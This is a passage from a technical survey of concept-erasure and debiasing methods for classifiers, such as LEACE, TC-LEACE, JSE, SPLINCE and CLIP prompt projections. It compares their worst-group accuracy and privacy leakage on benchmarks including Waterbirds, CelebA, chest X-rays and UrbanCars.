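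The paper recommends trying any removal method on a clean classifier first. It also proposes a spuriousness score, |1 − A/A*|, where A is the classifier's accuracy on conflicting examples and A* is that of a clean classifier. This score can improve while worst-group accuracy falls. In the two-feature example, where a clean head scores 84.1%, fitting LEACE on skewed data improves the spuriousness score from 0.24 to 0.09 but lowers worst-group accuracy from 63.9% to 56.2%. It is safer to judge a method by the accuracies of all four groups.

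LEACE deletes only one direction for a binary attribute, but as the two-feature example shows, one wrong direction is enough.

### Balancing the fitting sample

The simplest remedy is to give the four groups equal weight when fitting the layer. This makes the label and attribute independent in the weighted sample, which removes the part of the covariance that comes from the label.

Balancing the groups makes the estimate of a less precise. If 90% of 10,000 examples are aligned, the two conflicting groups have about 500 each. Discarding examples until all groups are that size leaves 2,000. Weighting keeps all 10,000, but the estimate is only about as precise as one from 3,600 examples in equal groups. If 99% are aligned, discarding leaves 200 examples, and weighting gives about the precision of 400 examples in equal groups. If label and attribute agree in every example, no weighting helps,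 because the data can't distinguish the two.

A balanced fit can also leave differences between the group means within each class, because it only equalises the means averaged over the two classes. If the attribute shifts the representation one way among positives and by the same amount in the opposite direction among negatives, the shifts cancel in the average and the layer removes nothing.

Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024) partly tested this in *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation*. They fine-tuned an image network on versions of Waterbirds in which between 50% and 90% of the images were aligned, erased the background from the last layer, refitted the head, and tested on images with no correlation between background and bird type. At 50%, worst-group accuracy was 87.6% with LEACE and 87.3% without erasure, so erasing the background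 did no harm when the fitting sample was balanced. But the encoder had been trained on the same balanced images and had no shortcut to repair, so the result doesn't show how well a balanced fit corrects an encoder that has one.

### Estimating the two subspaces together

The same paper's own remedy works on the skewed sample directly. Joint subspace estimation (JSE) looks for the directions of the label and of the attribute at the same time, and assumes that they are perpendicular. It works as follows:

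1. Fit two logistic regressions on the representations, one for the label and one for the attribute, and force their weight vectors to be perpendicular.
2. If the label's vector predicts the label better than a constant does, and better than it predicts the attribute, set that direction aside and return to step 1 with what remains. Stop when no such direction is left.
3. Apply the corresponding two tests to the attribute's vector. If it passes, remove it from the representations for good and start again with the label's directions restored. If it fails, stop.
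4. Refit the head on the representations without the attribute's directions.

The tests in steps 2 and 3 compare average losses and weight the four groups equally. INLP uses only the first test, so it also removes directions that predict the label better than they predict the attribute. In the two-feature example, the assumption holds, and the best perpendicular pair is x1 for the label and x2 for the attribute. JSE would therefore remove x2 and reach 84.1% in every group, even on skewed data.

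The Waterbirds results show the same reversal as the calculation. With 90% of the training images aligned, accuracy on the test set was:

| | Aligned groups | Conflicting groups |
|---|---|---|
| No layer | 98.4% and 92.0% | 77.5% and 72.9% |
| LEACE | 61.1% and 78.6% | 91.1% and 95.4% |
| JSE | 91.9% and 88.8% | 89.6% and 89.6% |

The damage from LEACE grew steadily with the correlation, while JSE hardly changed. These are the worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds:

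| Share aligned in training | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No layer | 87.3% | 85.2% | 83.6% | 81.7% | 72.4% |
| INLP | 87.4% | 88.5% | 85.2% | 81.0% | 71.8% |
| LEACE | 87.6% | 86.2% | 81.0% | 73.7% | 61.1% |
| JSE | 87.6% | 88.6% | 88.0% | 88.8% | 87.8% |

From 70% upwards, an owner who fitted LEACE on the skewed data would have done better to leave the classifier alone.

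The results on the other two datasets are less clear-cut. On CelebA at 90%, worst-group accuracy was 55.3% without a layer, 59.6% with LEACE and 74.4% with JSE. On MultiNLI, where the attribute was two exclamation marks at the end of the second sentence, the corresponding figures were 49.7%, 67.6% and 63.4%. LEACE also reversed the groups on MultiNLI, but the original classifier relied so heavily on the exclamation marks that worst-group accuracy still improved. Whether a badly fitted layer helps or hurts thus depends on how heavily the original classifier relied on the attribute.

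Holstege, Wouters and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning made the two sets of features overlap in the text model, which would violate the assumption that their directions are perpendicular. When they deliberately set the angle between the directions to 75 degrees in simulated data, JSE lost a little accuracy but still beat the other erasure methods. JSE also has trouble separating the directions when the sample is small and the correlation is strong. It did pass the check that Kumar, Tan and Sharma recommend, as it was the only method that caused no loss of accuracy when applied to a clean text classifier on MultiNLI.

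JSE does not guarantee linear guardedness, even on the data used to fit it. This matters little when only the classifier's decisions are important, but anyone who must guarantee that no linear probe can recover the attribute, for example to a regulator, would need another method.

### Preserving the covariance with the label

SPLINCE keeps the guarantee and adds a second constraint. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, who called it SPLICE when they introduced it, look for the map that changes the representations least while satisfying

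Pa = 0 and Pb = b

where b is the covariance between representation and label. The first constraint is linear guardedness. The second leaves b as it was, so the label stays linearly predictable.

For a binary label and attribute, the solution has the same form as LEACE:

r(x) = x − a · v·(x − μ)/(v·a)

LEACE estimates the attribute with the least-squares probe v = S⁻¹a. SPLINCE first subtracts from this probe whatever is correlated with the label:

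v = S⁻¹a − S⁻¹b · (b′S⁻¹a)/(b′S⁻¹b)

The new probe has no covariance with the label, so shifting x in proportion to the probe's estimate cannot change b. The method requires that a and b are not parallel. If the label and attribute always agree, a and b are the same and the two constraints cannot both be met.

On the skewed two-feature data, SPLINCE gives

r(x) = (x1 − 0.8·x2)/0.36 · (1, 0.8)

SPLINCE restores the covariance with the label to (1, 0.8), but its output still contains only multiples of x1 − 0.8·x2, because deleting one direction from two features leaves only one quantity. SPLINCE multiplies that quantity by a larger number, which amplifies signal and noise equally, so the accuracies are the same as with LEACE, 56.2% and 92.0%. In general, a head refitted without a penalty can make the same predictions after any projection that deletes the same directions. SPLINCE can therefore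 help only if the owner keeps the old head or refits it with a penalty on large weights. With a penalty, the amplification helps because the head can use a large signal with small weights.

Two experiments with penalised heads bear this out. In the first, a BERT model had to recognise professors among 75,000 biographies, with gender as the attribute. In the second, a multilingual model had to recognise toxic comments in English, German and French, with language as the attribute, and at the strongest setting 1,500 of 1,666 toxic training comments were in English. On test sets without the correlation, SPLINCE had higher average and worst-group accuracy than LEACE when the training correlation was strong. At 90% agreement in the biographies, LEACE kept only 7% of the squared length of b, and an orthogonal projection kept 0.1%. (In the two-feature example, LEACE keeps 5%.)

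SPLINCE helps only in some settings. On the full set of 28 occupations, where gender and occupation are less closely linked, a refitted head did no better after SPLINCE than after LEACE. Applying SPLINCE to more layers of a language model lowered its accuracy on a pronoun-resolution task.

The amplification can also distort a model's behaviour, so preserving a covariance evidently does not guarantee that the model will use it as before. Another test measured how strongly Meta's Llama 2 7B preferred "he" to "she" after prompts such as "The plumber wanted that". One score rated each occupation's stereotype, and another rated how strongly the word itself indicates gender, as "waitress" does. Before any erasure, one more point on the second score multiplied the odds of "he" by 15.7. LEACE lowered this factor to 12.1, while SPLINCE raised it to 24.3, and to 78.2 when applied to the last nine layers.

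### Why one layer cannot meet both targets

Erasure methods other than LEACE can also reverse the groups. He et al. prove that a representation that is linearly guarded over the whole population (global linear guardedness) cannot also be guarded within each class if the label and attribute are correlated and the representation keeps any linear signal about the label.

Let s be any linear score of the representation. Let π1 be the share of positives among examples with the attribute, π0 the share among the rest, and β = π1 − π0. Suppose that s is guarded within each class, so that positives have the mean score g1 and negatives the mean score g0, whatever their attribute. The mean score of everyone with attribute value z is then

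g0 + πz·(g1 − g0)

and the means for the two attribute values differ by β(g1 − g0). Global guardedness requires this difference to be zero. If β is not zero, g1 must equal g0, and the score no longer separates the classes on average.

The same proof implies that a globally guarded score can stay useful only by penalizing the attribute within each class. If positives score d higher than negatives in both attribute groups, examples with the attribute must score βd lower than the others in their class. In the two-feature example, β is 0.8 and x1 − 0.8·x2 separates the classes by 2, so the penalty that ruined performance on the aligned groups is 1.6.

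This limitation also applies to SPLINCE, which preserves the linear signal by design and so must leave covariance with the attribute in at least one class. Nonlinear methods have the same limitation. If the whole representation is independent of the attribute, any score computed from it that depends on the label must also depend on the attribute within some class. This is a known conflict in fair classification between equal outcomes across groups and equal error rates across groups.

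### Erasing within each class

TC-LEACE (task-conditional LEACE), the method that He and colleagues propose, gives up the global target. It computes the covariance between representation and attribute separately among negatives and among positives, as c0 and c1, and removes both. With C for the matrix whose columns are c0 and c1, the layer is

P = I − C(C′S⁻¹C)⁺C′S⁻¹

This is LEACE's formula for an attribute with several values, but with different columns. The covariance matrix S comes from both classes together. The same map applies to every input, so the owner needs labels to fit the layer but not to use it. Among affine maps that make the group means equal within each class, this one changes the representations least.

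On the skewed two-feature data, both c0 and c1 are (0, 0.36), and the formula gives

P = [1, 0; 0.4, 0]

The output is (x1, 0.4·x1). The existing head computes 1.235·x1, and its accuracy is 84.1% in every group, the same as with a balanced fit. Balancing removes the average of the two within-class differences, while TC-LEACE removes each of them, which takes out up to two directions instead of one. TC-LEACE therefore also removes opposite shifts, which can cancel in the average, but it has to estimate each direction from only one class. He and colleagues did not compare it with LEACE on a balanced sample, so an owner with enough data has reason to try both.

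### The chest X-ray test

The study considers a privacy problem in which a hospital shares representations of chest X-rays for detecting pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) but wants to hide which patients had a chest tube. Chest tubes are also a well-known shortcut for pneumothorax classifiers, because doctors use them to treat the condition.

The data were 19,237 X-rays from a hospital in Dunedin, New Zealand. Of the 1,423 images with a tube, 88% also showed a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of the rest, so β was 0.77. The researchers used a frozen encoder trained on chest X-rays, RAD-DINO. They fitted the erasure layers on some patients, trained attackers to find the tubes on others, and tested on a third set. All figures are AUROCs:

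| | No layer | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, linear model | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Tube within a diagnosis, linear attacker | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Tube within a diagnosis, best attacker | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

LEACE lowered the linear model's accuracy by 0.176, and TC-LEACE lowered it by 0.042. Within-class leakage, which is how much an attacker who knows the diagnosis can still learn about the tube, was practically the same under both, so LEACE's larger accuracy loss brought no extra protection of this kind. Two other encoders gave similar results, except that leakage was about 0.02 higher with TC-LEACE.

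LEACE hurt performance most on treated cases, as the proof predicts. Before erasure, the linear model ranked a treated pneumothorax above a scan with neither pneumothorax nor tube 95% of the time, and an untreated one 89% of the time. After LEACE, these figures fell to 61% and 81%, so treated cases became harder to rank correctly than untreated ones. With TC-LEACE, they were 89% and 85%.

An owner can estimate this loss before fitting anything. Suppose that scores are normally distributed with equal spread, and that the model ranks positives above negatives with probability A within each attribute group. For pairs that follow the correlation, such as a treated pneumothorax and a healthy scan without a tube, LEACE lowers this probability to

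Φ((1 − β)·Φ⁻¹(A))

where Φ is the normal distribution function. With A = 0.886 and β = 0.77 the result is 0.61, which matches the measured value. The match is partly luck, because LEACE also lowered A itself and equalised the means only approximately on new patients. Across the whole test the researchers' fuller version of the estimate was somewhat too pessimistic: it put the loss from pairs with different attribute values at 0.146, and the measured loss was 0.128.

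The LEACE representations would have passed two common audits. A linear probe for the tube, trained and tested on the fitting data, scored exactly 0.5, as it must. The other audit compares an attacker who sees only the representation with someone who knows only the diagnosis. Knowing the diagnosis gives an AUROC of ½ + β/2, or 0.886 here, and the attacker reached only 0.804. But an attacker who also knew the diagnosis could still tell which patients with the same diagnosis had a tube, with an AUROC of 0.771. The second audit would also have wrongly favoured LEACE over TC-LEACE, because the attacker without the diagnosis scored higher against TC-LEACE, at 0.857.

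Some of the remaining leakage came from estimation error. Only 170 images showed a tube without a pneumothorax, and about 100 of them were available to estimate a direction in 768 dimensions. When the researchers fitted the layers on the same representations they released, a linear attacker given the diagnosis scored 0.564 and 0.530 in the two classes after LEACE, and 0.502 and 0.483 after TC-LEACE. The proof shows that LEACE cannot avoid its excess over 0.5. Nonlinear attackers still reached 0.655 after TC-LEACE, so neither layer is enough where such attackers are a concern.

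One method, which Kim and colleagues used in their audit, did worse than no layer. It uses a regression to predict each patient's features from their actual attribute, then subtracts the prediction. Among patients with the same diagnosis, this raised a neural network's score for finding the tube from 0.877 to 0.944. The subtraction shifts the features of every patient with a tube by the same vector, which includes the part of the covariance that comes from the diagnosis, and this shift is easy to detect.

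### 85 pairs of facial attributes

A single pair of label and attribute can't show how the results depend on the correlation, so He and colleagues repeated the test on 85 pairs of CelebA attributes, such as lipstick as the label and blond hair as the attribute, with four general-purpose encoders. The value of β ranged from 0 to 0.68, and most pairs were only weakly correlated. The researchers fixed their hypotheses in advance and held out 80% of the people in the dataset until the main experiment.

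LEACE left within-class leakage in every case. The best attackers with access to the label still scored between 0.860 and 0.900 on average, and LEACE had removed less than a tenth of their advantage over chance. Most of the remaining leakage was nonlinear. For the CLIP encoder, a linear attacker with the label scored 0.579 overall and 0.619 in the most strongly correlated third of the pairs.

The failed hypothesis was that TC-LEACE would lose less task accuracy than LEACE over all 85 pairs. It concerned only the part of a linear model's loss that comes from comparing examples with different attribute values. TC-LEACE reduced this part from 0.011–0.014 to 0.004–0.007, depending on the encoder. But after correction for the study's twelve tests, the p-values were between 0.056 and 0.109, above the 0.05 threshold.

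The benefit of TC-LEACE varied with how strongly the label and attribute were correlated. In the third of pairs with the strongest correlation (|β| above about 0.11), it removed about two thirds of the loss. In the middle third it made almost no difference, and in the weakest third it was slightly worse than LEACE, probably because it deletes two directions instead of one. This breakdown was descriptive and not one of the planned tests, but it agrees with the theory and the X-ray results. TC-LEACE is worth using when the label and attribute are strongly correlated, and LEACE is enough when they are nearly independent.

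### What carries over to a classifier

The proof holds for any linear head, so it applies to a hiring screen as well as to shared X-rays. The leakage figures matter less for the hiring screen, because its linear head cannot use information that only a neural network can extract. TC-LEACE also guarantees that applicants with the same label get the same mean score regardless of sex, which is a linear version of equalized odds. Error rates at the threshold can still differ, and the study did not report them, so the screen's owner has to check them separately.

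The privacy setting also settles a question that a fairness setting leaves open. A hospital that shares data for diagnosing pneumothorax has accepted that the diagnosis hints at the tube. An employer may not accept that a score hints at sex, even if qualified applicants are more common in one group. The two-feature example shows what is at stake if a positive decision means an interview:

| | Interview rate, z = +1 | Interview rate, z = −1 | Average accuracy |
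|---|---|---|---|
| No layer | 85.9% | 14.1% | 88.7% |
| TC-LEACE, or LEACE on balanced data | 77.3% | 22.7% | 84.1% |
| LEACE on skewed data | 51.4% | 48.6% | 59.8% |

Erasing globally on the skewed data nearly equalises the interview rates by rejecting many qualified applicants from one group and inviting many unqualified ones from the other. Erasing within each class keeps any difference between the groups that is in the labels. If the labels are biased past hiring decisions, TC-LEACE preserves that bias as part of the task.

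## Working without attribute labels

LEACE and its variants require attribute labels, which the owner of a classifier may not have. The owner may not even know which attribute to look for. If the encoder handles both images and words, text can supply part of the missing information. The concepts inside the classifier and the distances between representations can also supply some of it.

### Describing the attribute in a prompt

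CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, trained to place images close to their captions. This allows zero-shot classification, which needs no training examples. The text encoder converts a prompt for each label, such as "a photo of a waterbird", into a vector, and each image gets the label whose prompt vector is most similar to its own. The prompt vectors act as the weights of a linear head.

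A prompt can describe an attribute just as well. Chuang, Jampani and colleagues (2023), in *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts*, encode prompts for the attribute's values, such as a land background and a water background, and put the vectors into the columns of a matrix T. They then project these directions out:

P = I − T(T′T)⁻¹T′

This method resembles mean projection, but it finds the direction from text instead of labelled examples. Chuang and colleagues apply the projection matrix P only to the embeddings of the label prompts. Since P is symmetric, (Pt)·x equals t·(Px) for any prompt embedding t and image embedding x, so projecting the image embeddings instead would give the same scores.

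Comparing the prompts also gives a quick check for bias before any removal. On Waterbirds, the landbird prompt had a cosine similarity of 0.75 with the land prompt and 0.66 with the water prompt. The waterbird prompt had a similarity of 0.65 with land and 0.70 with water. The head is therefore biased towards the matching background in both classes.

Projecting out a direction taken from text can remove evidence about the label, because the words for a water background may also be associated with waterbirds. In the two-feature example, the right direction to remove is (0, 1), that of the attribute feature x2. If the prompt gives (0.6, 0.8) instead, the projection leaves only 0.8·x1 − 0.6·x2, which is correct in 57.9% of aligned cases and 91.9% of conflicting ones. The classifier still uses x2 but with the opposite sign, as it did when LEACE was fitted on skewed data. Projecting out the span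 of two prompts also removes their average as well as their difference, so it removes whatever the two descriptions have in common.

To reduce such errors, Chuang and colleagues calibrate the projection with pairs of prompts that differ only in the attribute, such as "a photo of a male doctor" and "a photo of a female doctor". They look for a matrix that stays close to P but brings the vectors in each pair together. The resulting matrix shrinks a vector's components along the directions in which the pairs differ, then applies P. With a single pair whose vectors differ by d, it divides the component along d by 1 + λ|d|², where λ sets the strength of the calibration.

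Worst-group accuracy with the larger of their two CLIP encoders was:

| | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 45.3% | 72.8% |
| Projection | 61.4% | 71.1% |
| Calibrated projection | 68.8% | 76.1% |

The smaller encoder gained more from calibration, going from 39.6% to 74.0% on Waterbirds and from 75.9% to 82.2% on CelebA. (The paper also reports that plain projection lowered the smaller encoder's CelebA figure to 61.4%. But all three numbers in that entry are identical to the larger encoder's on Waterbirds, so this may be a copying error.)

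Calibration worked less well in a later test. In *CHOQOLATE*, Kazmierczak, Cohen and Clausel (2026) got 64.1% on Waterbirds with the calibrated projection but only 11.4% on CelebA, where their untreated classifier reached 23.9% and the plain projection 32.0%. The set-ups clearly differed, since their untreated classifier did far worse than zero-shot CLIP had for Chuang and colleagues, but an owner still can't assume that calibration is safe on a new task.

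### Asking a language model for the attribute

Someone still has to think of the attribute before writing a prompt for it. RoboShot, the method in *Zero-Shot Robustification of Zero-Shot Models* (2023), instead uses a language model to list concepts that are likely to help or harm the classification, working only from a description of the task. RoboShot encodes these concepts as text, removes the component of each embedding along the harmful ones and strengthens the component along the helpful ones.

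Molahasani, Motamedi and colleagues (2025), in *PRISM*, also start from a language model, but they learn the projection instead of calculating it from the attribute's name. The language model gets the names of the labels and proposes attributes that tend to accompany them, as deserts accompany camels. It then writes scene descriptions that combine every label with every attribute. Training adjusts a projection to meet two goals:

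1. Descriptions with the same label and different attributes should end up close together.
2. Descriptions with different labels and the same attribute should be no more similar than a fixed margin allows.

PRISM learns its projection from text alone but applies it to images as well as prompts. This assumes that a bias in the images has a counterpart in the text. A variant, PRISM-mini, skips the training and projects out the attribute words using Chuang and colleagues' formula.

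These methods improved zero-shot classification on Waterbirds in a comparison by Mertia and colleagues. Worst-group accuracy was 39.6% for plain CLIP, 41.9% with RoboShot, 53.4% with PRISM-mini and 67.9% with PRISM. But a linear head trained on the unedited image vectors reached 73.7%, while the same kind of head trained after any of the three corrections reached between 63.6% and 70.6%. An owner with enough labelled images to train a head should therefore compare a prompt-based correction with that head as well as with zero-shot CLIP.

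### Rewriting the representation as a short list of words

Another approach translates the whole image vector into words, so that the owner can delete the unwanted ones. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, use a vocabulary of 10,000 single words and 5,000 two-word phrases, taken from the captions of a large image collection. (Their method has nothing to do with SPLINCE.)

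Let C be the matrix whose columns are the text vectors of these terms, and x the image vector. SpLiCE looks for weights w, none of them negative, that minimise

|Cw − x|² + 2λ·(sum of the weights)

The first term makes the weighted words add up to something close to the image. The second pushes most weights to exactly zero, so that about 10 to 30 words remain. Image and text vectors occupy different regions of CLIP's space, so SpLiCE first subtracts each kind's average from its vectors. To edit an image, the owner sets the weights of the unwanted words to zero and adds up the rest.

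Bhalla and colleagues tested how precise such an edit is on CelebA. After they deleted the terms for glasses, the accuracy of a linear head that detects glasses fell from 88% to 59%, while the accuracy of a gender head fell from 89% to 85%. On Waterbirds, they deleted "bamboo", "forest", "hiking", "rainforest" and phrases containing "forest". Accuracy on waterbirds on land rose from 48% to 60%, and accuracy on landbirds on land fell by one point. They don't report results for the two groups on water, so the effect on worst-group accuracy is unknown.

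The word lists can also reveal a shortcut. In the Waterbirds training set, "bamboo" had the highest average weight of any term among landbirds (0.0196, compared with 0.0007 among waterbirds). This shows that the data are skewed, but not that the classifier has learned the skew. The translation also loses information, and zero-shot accuracy on VOC 2007, a standard image collection, fell from 92% to 83% before any edit.

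SEM, a sparse method (Mertia et al., 2026), does not require naming the attribute. It maps text vectors to a large number of units and compares their responses to ten paraphrases of a label's name and to 328 neutral captions. It then suppresses the units that do not respond specifically to the label, on the assumption that they are probably spurious. Because SEM leaves the image vectors unchanged, it can improve zero-shot classification but has no effect on a head trained on images.

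Kazmierczak and colleagues remove spurious concepts from a trained classifier instead of from each image. The classifier's input is a list of similarities between the image and named concepts, and they set every weight that involves a spurious concept to zero. Worst-group accuracy rose from 46.5% to 68.3% on Waterbirds and from 23.9% to 37.8% on CelebA, though it varied by 10 to 12 points between runs. They took the list of spurious concepts from the dataset definitions, but someone who doesn't know which shortcut their classifier uses would not have such a list.

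### Concepts inside the classifier

Most image classifiers have no text encoder. Vitry and colleagues look for the shortcut in the classifier's own representations and errors, using held-out images with ordinary labels and no attribute labels. They proceed as follows:

1. For each label, collect the images that the classifier assigns to it, cut them into patches, and compute the representation of each patch.
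2. Approximate every patch's representation as a sum of ten concept vectors, each multiplied by an amount that is zero or positive. The technique is called non-negative matrix factorisation. A person can see what a concept stands for by looking at the patches that contain most of it.
3. For each misclassified image, calculate which small change to the representation would reduce the error fastest. Take a step in that direction and break the result down into concepts again.
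4. Score each concept by how consistently the step switches it on in images that the classifier wrongly failed to assign to the label, and off in images that it wrongly assigned to it. The score is the average of the two rates.
5. Subtract the concepts that score above 0.55 from every representation, and restore the representation's original length before it enters the head.

Two misclassified images show why the score picks out shortcuts. When a waterbird on land is misclassified as a landbird, the corrective step can add water to the representation, which already contains the features of a waterbird. When a landbird on water is misclassified as a waterbird, the step can remove the water, but there are no waterbird features to remove. With two labels and a linear head, the gradient always points along the difference between the two labels' weight vectors, so the score depends on which concepts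 the head uses and which of them the misclassified images lacked or contained.

The concepts with high scores on Waterbirds did show backgrounds. An automatic labelling tool described the main one for landbirds with terms such as "bamboo", and the one for waterbirds with "wave" and "sea". Over ten training runs, the results were:

| | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, no suppression | 82.1% | 45.9% |
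| Waterbirds, high-scoring concepts | 86.4% | 63.8% |
| Waterbirds, random concepts | 84.8% | 43.7% |
| CelebA, no suppression | 95.3% | 43.4% |
| CelebA, high-scoring concepts | 94.9% | 53.8% |
| CelebA, random concepts | 94.1% | 45.4% |

The random control suppressed the same number of concepts. On Waterbirds, the comparison with this control is good evidence that the score's choice of concepts matters. On CelebA, the random result is uncertain by 17.9 points either way, so the chosen concepts' 8-point advantage could be due to chance.

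It is also unclear what the CelebA concepts represent. Vitry and colleagues measured how well the presence of each concept matched the annotated gender, from 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect match). The chosen concepts averaged 0.16 and the others 0.12, and none exceeded 0.4. For backgrounds in Waterbirds, the averages were 0.39 and 0.15. The CelebA patches showed hair, lips, foreheads and eye make-up. Gender affects the whole face, so a method that works with small patches finds only fragments of it. Although performance on the worst group improved, an owner could not use this result to show that a classifier no longer depends on gender.

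The method failed on coloured digits, where each digit usually appeared in its own colour. Suppression lowered worst-group accuracy from 31.2% to between 15.0% and 30.4%, depending on the held-out set. Vitry and colleagues suggest that the concepts for colour also contained part of the digits' shapes. When they applied the method to a classifier trained without the shortcut, its worst-group accuracy fell from 88.3% to 82.4% or 75.5%. No concept in that classifier scored above 0.7, so a stricter threshold would have left the classifier unchanged. But they chose their threshold of 0.55 by comparing scores with known attributes, which an owner without attribute labels can't do.

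Attribute labels are still worth collecting where possible. Kirichenko and colleagues retrain the last layer with these labels and reach 92.9% on Waterbirds and 88.3% on CelebA. The comparison slightly exaggerates the difference on Waterbirds because Vitry and colleagues used a smaller network there.

Edits at earlier layers may achieve more. In *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, Chen, Li and Peng (2026) break down the computation inside a CLIP image encoder into sparse concepts across all layers, and disable the concepts that matter only for images with one kind of background. This raised accuracy on waterbirds on land from 48% to 71%, while SpLiCE reached 60% and disabling random concepts gave 22%. However, they found these concepts by comparing training images with water and land backgrounds, so someone has to sort images by the attribute first. They also report results only for the two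 groups on land.

### Two shortcuts at once

Waterbirds and CelebA each have one planted shortcut, and a language model can easily guess that waterbirds appear near water. UrbanCars is harder because it has two shortcuts. The label is urban car or country car, and the object added to the background may be a fire hydrant or a cow. The dataset is designed to expose the whac-a-mole problem, in which correcting one shortcut makes a classifier rely more on another.

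Mertia and colleagues used it to compare corrections for frozen CLIP vectors. In addition to the methods already described, they tested FairerCLIP, which learns a nonlinear transformation that makes the representation less dependent on an attribute named by the owner. The table shows accuracy in the worst group where both shortcuts point to the wrong label. The first column is for zero-shot classification with prompts, and the second is for a linear head trained on the corrected vectors.

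| | Zero-shot | Trained head |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.0% | 38.7% |
| RoboShot | 0.0% | 8.1% |
| PRISM-mini | 6.5% | 11.3% |
| PRISM-mini, true attributes named | 9.7% | 21.0% |
| PRISM | 1.6% | 3.2% |
| PRISM, true attributes named | 30.6% | 17.7% |
| FairerCLIP | 58.1% | 8.1% |
| SEM | 61.3% | 38.7% (no effect) |

Every method that gets its attributes from a language model did worse than a head trained on uncorrected vectors. Not every method that uses text fails, since SEM and FairerCLIP beat 38.7% in the zero-shot setting. The single-run percentages are all multiples of 1/62, which suggests that the worst group has only 62 test images. If so, a figure near 40% has a margin of error of about 12 points either way, and SEM classified only two more images correctly than FairerCLIP.

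One possible reason for the failure is that the language model named the wrong attributes. Its proposals are based on which things appear together in the world, but the second shortcut in UrbanCars comes from how its creators assembled the pictures. To test this, Mertia and colleagues replaced the proposals with expert descriptions of the true backgrounds and objects, but only for PRISM and PRISM-mini. Both improved, but neither came close to the uncorrected head.

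Mertia and colleagues blame the remaining failure on overlap between the two shortcuts. They computed a direction for each shortcut from its prompts, excluding label information, and found a cosine similarity of 0.58 between the two directions. Removing one direction therefore removes part of the other, but √(1 − 0.58²) = 81% of the other's length remains. A newly trained head can give that remainder more weight and rely on the second shortcut instead of the first.

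Overlap explains why removing one shortcut is not enough, but it probably isn't the whole explanation. PRISM-mini projects out the vectors for all the named attributes together, so nothing remains along either text direction, however much they overlap. The classifier still ended up below the uncorrected head, so it must have lost something useful as well. Mertia and colleagues also suggest that removing several attributes can delete evidence about the label. This is likely on UrbanCars, because the words "urban" and "country" describe the cars as well as their surroundings. Consistent with this, the trained head's overall accuracy fell from 81.2% to 76.6% with PRISM-mini and to 67.9% with PRISM, even with the true attributes named.

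### Learning from similar pairs

Mertia and colleagues propose an alternative that doesn't name the attribute. In CLIP's embedding space, two UrbanCars images with the same label and background had an average cosine similarity of 0.630. The average was 0.589 for pairs that differed only in background and 0.584 for pairs that differed only in label. The background therefore affects the similarity between two images almost as much as the label does.

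Two images with different labels are therefore most likely to be close together if they share a shortcut. Of the 16 million such pairs in the training set, 18.1% shared the background, the object or both. Mertia and colleagues selected the 986 most similar pairs, of which 94.8% shared at least one shortcut. Nearly half of the selected pairs shared both, compared with 0.9% of all pairs. The selection uses only labels and distances, so it doesn't require knowing the shortcuts or how many there are.

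They then learn a matrix W that transforms every representation:

1. Select the pairs with different labels whose similarity exceeds a threshold. Also select a comparable number of pairs with the same label whose similarity is below a second threshold.
2. Start with W equal to the identity matrix, which changes nothing.
3. Adjust W to push the first kind of pair apart and pull the second kind together. Each pair stops counting once it has passed a set margin.
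4. Train a linear head on the transformed vectors, rescaled to length 1.

W has about 590,000 entries, while the encoder has about 300 million parameters. On UrbanCars, worst-group accuracy rose from 38.7% to 81.2% and overall accuracy from 81.2% to 90.6%. The worst group has only 62 images, but its gain is much larger than the margin of error for that sample size. Both kinds of pair were needed for this gain. In a single run, worst-group accuracy was 83.9% with both, 48.4% with pushing alone, and 6.5% with pulling alone.

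The method also helped on datasets with a single shortcut, though less. On Waterbirds, it raised the worst-group accuracy of a trained head from 73.7% to 80.0%. On BFFHQ, a face dataset where the label is age and the shortcut is a demographic attribute, accuracy rose from 78.0% to 84.0% when 0.5% of the training images conflicted with the shortcut. PRISM was close behind at 83.2%. The choice of encoder also made a large difference. With DINOv3, which is trained on images alone, an uncorrected head already reached 80.7% on UrbanCars. The correction raised this to 83.9%, a difference of two images.

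W starts as the identity and changes gradually, so it normally remains invertible and removes no information, which means it is not strictly an erasure layer. Any linear score of the transformed vector Wx is also a linear score of x, so apart from the rescaling in step 4, W doesn't let the head compute any new scores. It makes better solutions easier to reach in training when a penalty or a limited number of steps keeps the weights small. An owner who fits the head differently may lose part of the gain. A probe can probably still predict the background from the transformed vectors, so the method is unsuitable for hiding an attribute from people who receive the representation.

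The method also requires a class label for every image used to learn W. It requires conflicting examples, because if a background is typical of one class, any pair with that background but different class labels must include an image that breaks the pattern. It has two thresholds and two margins, which Mertia and colleagues tuned on held-out images for each dataset. Results were stable over a broad range of thresholds, except where very few pairs qualified. However, tuning the thresholds and margins for worst-group accuracy requires attribute labels for the held-out images.

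### Choosing a source

Some methods work only with certain encoders. Prompts require an encoder that shares its embedding space with text. The factorisation by Vitry and colleagues requires representations without negative numbers. Many convolutional networks produce these, but CLIP's final vectors contain negative values. Learning from similar pairs works with any encoder.

An owner who knows the attribute can also use a text encoder to produce rough attribute labels. In the comparison by Chuang and colleagues, one baseline retrained the head on balanced groups, using CLIP's zero-shot guesses in place of group labels. With the larger encoder, the better version of this baseline reached a worst-group accuracy of 65.9% on Waterbirds and 83.7% on CelebA. Calibrated projection did slightly better on Waterbirds and clearly worse on CelebA. The guessed labels could also be used to fit LEACE, though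 mistakes in them would carry over into the fitted layer.

If the attribute is unknown, similar pairs are the better starting point when the owner can train a new head and has enough conflicting images. They have the strongest results on UrbanCars, and a person can look through a few hundred of them to see what the images share. That inspection matters because images with different labels may share a background or may be similar for legitimate reasons, as when two species of bird look alike, and similarity alone can't distinguish the two cases. The method by Vitry and colleagues is the better choice when the existing head has to stay, as long as the classifier makes enough errors and the shortcut occupies a definite part of the image.

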